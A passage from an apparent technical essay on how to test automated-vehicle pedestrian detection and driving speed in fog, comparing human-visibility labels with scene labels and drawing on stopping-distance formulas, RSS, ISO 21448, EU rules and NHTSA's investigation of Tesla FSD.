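Testers who use visibility labels rely on people to judge what an image shows. If nobody can find a pedestrian in the fog, testers can excuse a detector for missing her. But she may still be in the road, and a car that drives on as though it were empty could hit her. The weight given to human sight should therefore depend on whether the test concerns the perception software or the whole vehicle.

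### Why testers use human sight

One reason to excuse the detector is that no program can report what an image doesn't contain. In the earlier example of fog with 50 m visibility, the pedestrian's coat and the pavement round to the same grey level beyond about 88 m. If the correct answer there is still "pedestrian", the detector can only pass by guessing, and a tester who counts lucky guesses as correct will overestimate how far away the detector can find pedestrians. However, this argument only excuses misses beyond 88 m. People lose sight of her at about 38 m if they need a contrast of 5%, so the argument doesn't justify basing the limit on human sight.

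The argument for using human sight as the standard is that people already do the driving. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* argues that software taking over a human task should at least cope with every change that doesn't affect human perception. Engineers use machine learning for vision because nobody can write down exactly what makes something look like a car, so they have no ordinary specification to test against. They can measure human performance and use that instead.

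The words "at the minimum" make human sight a lower limit. The requirement doesn't cover images outside the human-tolerated range, so it doesn't make missing an object in them acceptable.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has drawn a stronger conclusion from the same premise. When Tesla stopped using radar in 2021, he argued that "Humans drive with eyes & biological neural nets", so cameras and artificial networks were the way to a general solution. Jalopnik quotes him in *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* and asks why a carmaker would not use technology that perceives more than people can, since fog and glare have little effect on radar. Musk's argument is reasonable for conditions in which people drive well, but weak for thick fog, where people drive safely only if they slow down.

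### Objections to the human standard

The most serious objection is that a car can still hit a pedestrian hidden by fog. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules associated with Mobileye. It discusses drivers who say "but I couldn't see him" after an accident, and notes that the usual reply is that they should have been more careful. The driver may be excused for not seeing the pedestrian but is still at fault for driving too fast to stop.

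Cameras can also record differences that people can't see. In the fog example, the pedestrian differs from the pavement by at least one grey level up to about 77 m, twice as far as people can see her. A detector that uses these differences is better than a person, but gets no credit under a human standard. Tesla has made a similar claim about glare. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reports in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that Tesla said "direct photon-counting" eliminates the performance loss from glare in Tesla's cameras. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed this or in which vehicles.

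A vehicle also has more evidence than one camera frame. Its camera may have captured the pedestrian a second earlier, or its radar may still detect an object the camera no longer can. Panwar and colleagues deliberately left the radar data undegraded in their simulated fog, so a system that combines radar and camera could find a car that nobody can see in the photograph. A visibility label based only on the photograph sets too low a standard for that system.

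A vehicle can sometimes improve its own view. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear. It notes that wipers can deal with general rain, headlights with darkness, and exposure compensation with light shining into the camera. A frame may therefore be too dark to read because the vehicle failed to switch on its lights, and no label on the frame would show that.

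People also miss things they could have seen, which *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* attributes to carelessness, looking at another part of the road, and physical limits. The human standard depends on how long people look, which was a fifth of a second per photograph in the 2022 experiment and hours for the ACDC annotators.

Matching human drivers may not be enough. Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, point out that automated vehicles are expected to have a lower risk of collision than human drivers. A test that allows vehicles every human limitation can't show whether they meet this expectation.

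A developer who decides which images are too hard can leave its own failures out of the count, even without intending to deceive. Hoss warns that a tester who excludes an area may leave out someone who matters, such as a pedestrian far from the road who is running towards the junction. Gaps in record-keeping can also hide failures. NHTSA reports that limits in Tesla's internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and believes that this could have led to under-reporting. Those labels described crashes rather than images, but the count of failures still depended on them.

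### Keeping both labels

A tester can answer several of these objections by storing both a scene label and a visibility label for every object and reporting results under each label. Sakaridis and colleagues already store both for every pixel of their night photographs, and testers can do the same for bounding boxes.

In the earlier detection example, fog covers 100 pedestrians, and people can see 80 of them if the borderline cases count as visible. The detector finds 67 of those 80 and 2 of the 20 hidden ones. Suppose the developer now takes the 13 visible pedestrians that the detector missed and relabels them as hidden.

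| Result | Original labels | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Recall for visible pedestrians | 84% (67 of 80) | 100% (67 of 67) |
| Recall for hidden pedestrians | 10% (2 of 20) | 6% (2 of 33) |
| Recall for all pedestrians | 69% (69 of 100) | 69% (69 of 100) |
| Share of pedestrians labelled hidden | 20% | 33% |

The developer can raise the first number to 100% without changing the detector, by relabelling missed pedestrians as hidden. This can't change the third number, which depends only on who was in the street. The relabelling also raises the share of hidden pedestrians, so readers can notice it unless they see only the first number.

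The vehicle's designers need the third number even if the detector isn't at fault for missing hidden pedestrians, because 31 of the 100 pedestrians were missing from the list of objects the car uses to plan its movements.

If the vehicle has other sensors, the tester needs to record what they detected too. A pedestrian might be hidden from the camera but produce 30 lidar points, and the combined system should then find her. The tester should therefore specify the sensor when labeling an object "hidden".

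### "Nothing detected" and "cannot see there"

Planning software uses the list of detected objects to choose a path and a speed. If that list is empty, the planner may treat the road as clear, even when the detector found nothing because fog hid the road. A test can easily miss the difference between an empty road and a hidden one. In FogDrive, about one in five front-camera frames contains no labelled vehicle, mostly because Panwar and colleagues included roads with little traffic. A detector that returns nothing is right on all of those frames in every density of fog, although in thick fog it can't detect whether the distant road is empty.

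The planner can act on an output of "cannot see there." Sakaridis and colleagues make this argument for their "invalid" label, which can warn the driving system not to rely on a prediction that might have missed a pedestrian. Graubohm and colleagues similarly assume that the planner receives the position and shape of every hidden area, and they list the perception system's ability to detect such areas among the factors that affect a safe speed. In fog, the output could simply be the distance up to which the system can reliably detect a person.

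This also solves a problem with the steering-angle rule described at the beginning. In a blank frame, the correct steering angle depends on a bend that the fog hides, but the correct speed doesn't depend on anything hidden. If the foggy street looks identical with and without the pedestrian, no system can tell the two apart, but the vehicle should slow down in both. The tester can therefore specify the right behaviour without knowing the right label.

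### How fast a car may go in fog

A car can stop in time if it detects a hazard at a distance greater than its stopping distance. That distance has two parts, the road it covers before the brakes act and the road it covers while braking. Graubohm and colleagues solve for the highest speed that allows the car to stop:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{t^2a^2 + 2ad} - ta$$

Here *d* is the distance to the hazard when the car first detects it, *t* is the reaction time and *a* is the braking deceleration. The formula was derived for people hidden behind parked vehicles, but the same physics applies to a stationary object that comes into view through fog.

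Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h), reacts in 1 s and brakes at 5 m/s². It covers 20 m before it starts to brake and another 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m while braking, a total of 60 m. If it first detects a stopped car 50 m ahead, it has only 30 m left for braking and hits the stopped car at 10 m/s. The formula gives the highest safe speed as

$$\sqrt{1^2 \times 5^2 + 2 \times 5 \times 50} - 5 = \sqrt{525} - 5 \approx 17.9 \text{ m/s}$$

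or about 64 km/h. This assumes that the car detects the hazard at the full 50 m. As the earlier calculation showed, an official visibility of 50 m doesn't mean that people see every object at 50 m. The table uses the distances from that calculation with the same reaction time and braking.

| What the car must detect | Distance | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| The coat's last grey level of difference | 77 m | 23.2 m/s (84 km/h) |
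| An object detectable at the official visibility | 50 m | 17.9 m/s (64 km/h) |
| The same coat, at a contrast of 5% | 38 m | 15.1 m/s (54 km/h) |
| A coat only 20 levels darker than the pavement, at a contrast of 5% | 12 m | 7.0 m/s (25 km/h) |

A car that could detect a pedestrian at 77 m could safely continue at 20 m/s, while a car that sees only as well as people do would have to slow to about 15 m/s. The vehicle's speed should therefore depend on its own tested detection distance. Human sight is a useful standard for judging the detector, but driving at a speed suited to human sight is unsafe if the car's detector is worse than a person.

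The safe speed also depends on how hard the vehicle can brake. Graubohm and colleagues use 6.5 m/s² as the lower end of what ordinary cars achieve, which would allow 19.8 m/s with 50 m of visibility. They also note that deceleration can fall below 1 m/s² in winter, and at 1 m/s² the limit is about 9 m/s. Fog often comes with a wet or icy road, so a planner that adjusts only for visibility may still choose too high a speed.

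Human drivers have the same duty. Britain's Highway Code, for example, tells them to drive at a speed that lets them stop well within the distance they can see to be clear. On a road too narrow for two cars to pass, an oncoming car also needs room to stop, so if each has half of the 50 m, the limit falls to 11.6 m/s.

The car also needs time to slow down. At a gentle 1 m/s², going from 20 to 17.9 m/s takes about two seconds and 40 m, and until then the car can't stop within the distance it can see. It should begin to slow when it detects fog ahead, or when its detection distance starts to shrink. Stopping is a poor alternative on a fast road, because the driver behind may not see the stationary car in time.

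### People hidden behind parked vehicles

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* proposes RSS, which lets a driver assume that hidden road users will behave reasonably. For example, the driver can assume that a hidden car is not going far too fast, and that a pedestrian behind a parked car will not jump out. If drivers instead had to assume that every hidden place contained a vehicle moving at the worst possible speed, they could never join a main road when a building blocked part of the view, because there might always be a fast enough car behind it.

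The rules for responding to another road user apply from the "exposure time", the first moment when nothing blocks the view between the vehicle and that road user. The paper gives examples of views blocked by a building or fence, a parked car, or the car in front, and of the limited view to the rear when changing lanes. It doesn't discuss fog there, although it mentions the limited range of sensors.

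A parked car hides a strip beside the lane, so a pedestrian behind it has to move before she is in danger. Fog can hide the lane itself, where someone may already be standing or a car may have broken down. The assumption that nobody will suddenly step out doesn't cover either case, but the stopping-distance rule does, without any assumption about how people behave.

Graubohm and colleagues criticise how RSS treats hidden pedestrians. Under RSS, slowing for every possible pedestrian is "over defensive". But according to another Mobileye document, a car that hits a pedestrian emerging from behind something is free of responsibility only if it stopped accelerating as soon as it could see her and its average speed from then until the collision was lower than hers. Graubohm and colleagues calculate that a car may have to drive below 10 km/h near hidden areas to meet these conditions, even before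 anyone appears. They also object that RSS mainly settles who is responsible rather than whether the risk is acceptable.

Their own simulation shows that caution has drawbacks. In it, a vehicle 2.1 m wide passed three parked camper vans at a distance of 0.325 m on a street with a 30 km/h limit. They assumed a pedestrian walking at 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 1 s and braking at 6.5 m/s².

| Treatment of hidden people | Average speed while passing | Total travel time |
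|---|---|---|
| None | 8.33 m/s | 16.8 s |
| Example assumptions | 2.86 m/s | 29.1 s |
| Extremely pessimistic assumptions | 0.52 m/s | 76.0 s |

Even with the moderate assumptions, the car slowed almost to a standstill at each van, and a child running faster than 1.6 m/s could still have been hit. Graubohm and colleagues conclude that developers should not decide alone which collisions to accept, and call for a public debate. Their example is extreme because the vehicle had almost no room to move sideways. They find that keeping further away from parked vehicles greatly reduces the need to slow down, but a car in fog cannot steer away from the hidden area because it lies straight ahead.

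### What standards and regulations ask

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise even though no part has broken. A typical case is a camera that works perfectly but can't see through fog. The standard uses the term "triggering condition" for a circumstance that exposes such a weakness. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) describes rain as a typical triggering condition, and *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) cites research on how fog affects object detection by car cameras.

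Under this approach, a developer can't dismiss a blank frame as an invalid input, because fog is foreseeable. The developer can add a sensor, make the car slow down, hand control to a driver, or exclude thick fog from the conditions in which the system may operate. Excluding thick fog still requires the car to recognise it. Some risk remains whatever the developer does, and Graubohm and colleagues cite clause 6 of the standard as requiring developers to judge that risk against acceptance criteria. They add that there are no agreed criteria for automated driving.

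The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, on approving fully automated vehicles, is no more specific about speed. It requires "risk minimising behaviour" when a critical situation could become imminent, including one involving a pedestrian hidden from view, but doesn't define that behaviour. It also requires the vehicle to slow by at least 20 km/h before hitting a pedestrian who emerges from a hidden place. Graubohm and colleagues think this is physically impossible in some cases, because the pedestrian can appear at any distance.

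Standard crash-avoidance tests don't fill the gap. In one test by Euro NCAP, the European consumer safety programme, a child-sized dummy moves out from behind a large parked vehicle at 5 km/h as the car approaches. Because the test fixes the car's speed, it measures how well the car reacts but can't show whether it would have slowed down beforehand. An automated car that slowed by itself could also miss the dummy unless the testers adjusted the dummy's timing.

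### Investigations and tests since 2025

The largest recent investigation into what cars do when their cameras cannot see concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras and requires a driver to supervise it. NHTSA opened it in 2024 to determine whether the system failed "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*). By March 2026, NHTSA had narrowed the question to whether the system detects that its view is degraded and warns the driver.

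NHTSA identified nine crashes in conditions such as glare, fog and dust, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's system did not detect that its view was impaired, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. In the additional crashes NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, the system also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that an update to how the system detects degraded views might have affected three of the nine crashes.

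These real crashes show what can happen on the road, but not how often the system copes with fog. NHTSA asks for the missing information in its letter of July 2026. It asks in which conditions the system keeps driving, in which it hands over to the driver, and which it can't recognise. It also asks for the greatest distance at which the system detects objects in fog, smoke and glare (the *d* in the stopping formula), and for any braking the car does before handing over.

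The delays raised in the letter have the same effect as a longer reaction time. Suppose the system needs a second to recognise the fog and the driver needs two more to take over and brake. With a total delay of 3 s instead of 1 s, the highest safe speed with 50 m of visibility falls from 17.9 to 11.9 m/s. A warning is therefore not enough unless the car also slows down, and it is useless if the driver doesn't respond. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that a driver whose Tesla struck a police car in October 2026 said he had been asleep with FSD on, though investigators had not confirmed that the system was active. According to the article, the visibility investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

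In November 2026, Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to a group of early users. In its announcement, reprinted in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla claims "more natural speed handling" in bad weather. Speed in bad weather is the right behaviour to work on, but natural speeds are not necessarily safe, since human drivers often go too fast to stop within the distance they can see.

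Research has mostly tested perception and then inferred what the car would do. In one scenario of *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a parked vehicle partly hides a stop sign, and the detectors recognise the sign with enough confidence only within 13.55 m. According to the paper, a car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) may not be able to stop before the sign. With a reaction time of 1 s and braking at 5 m/s², it would need to have slowed to 7.7 m/s or less to stop in time. The result does not show whether a car would slow down.

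Closed test sites could provide that evidence. According to *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, one such site, Jtown, can produce rain, fog, sunlight and street lighting on demand, and researchers use these sites mainly to test perception. A tester could first place a stationary dummy in the fog and measure the distance at which the car reliably detects it. If this is 40 m, the highest safe speed is 15.6 m/s with the same reaction time and braking. The tester would then remove the dummy and let the car choose its own speed in the same fog. The car would fail if it exceeded 15.6 m/s, even though there is nothing to hit. It should also return to its normal speed in a second run in clear air, because otherwise a car that always drives slowly would pass.
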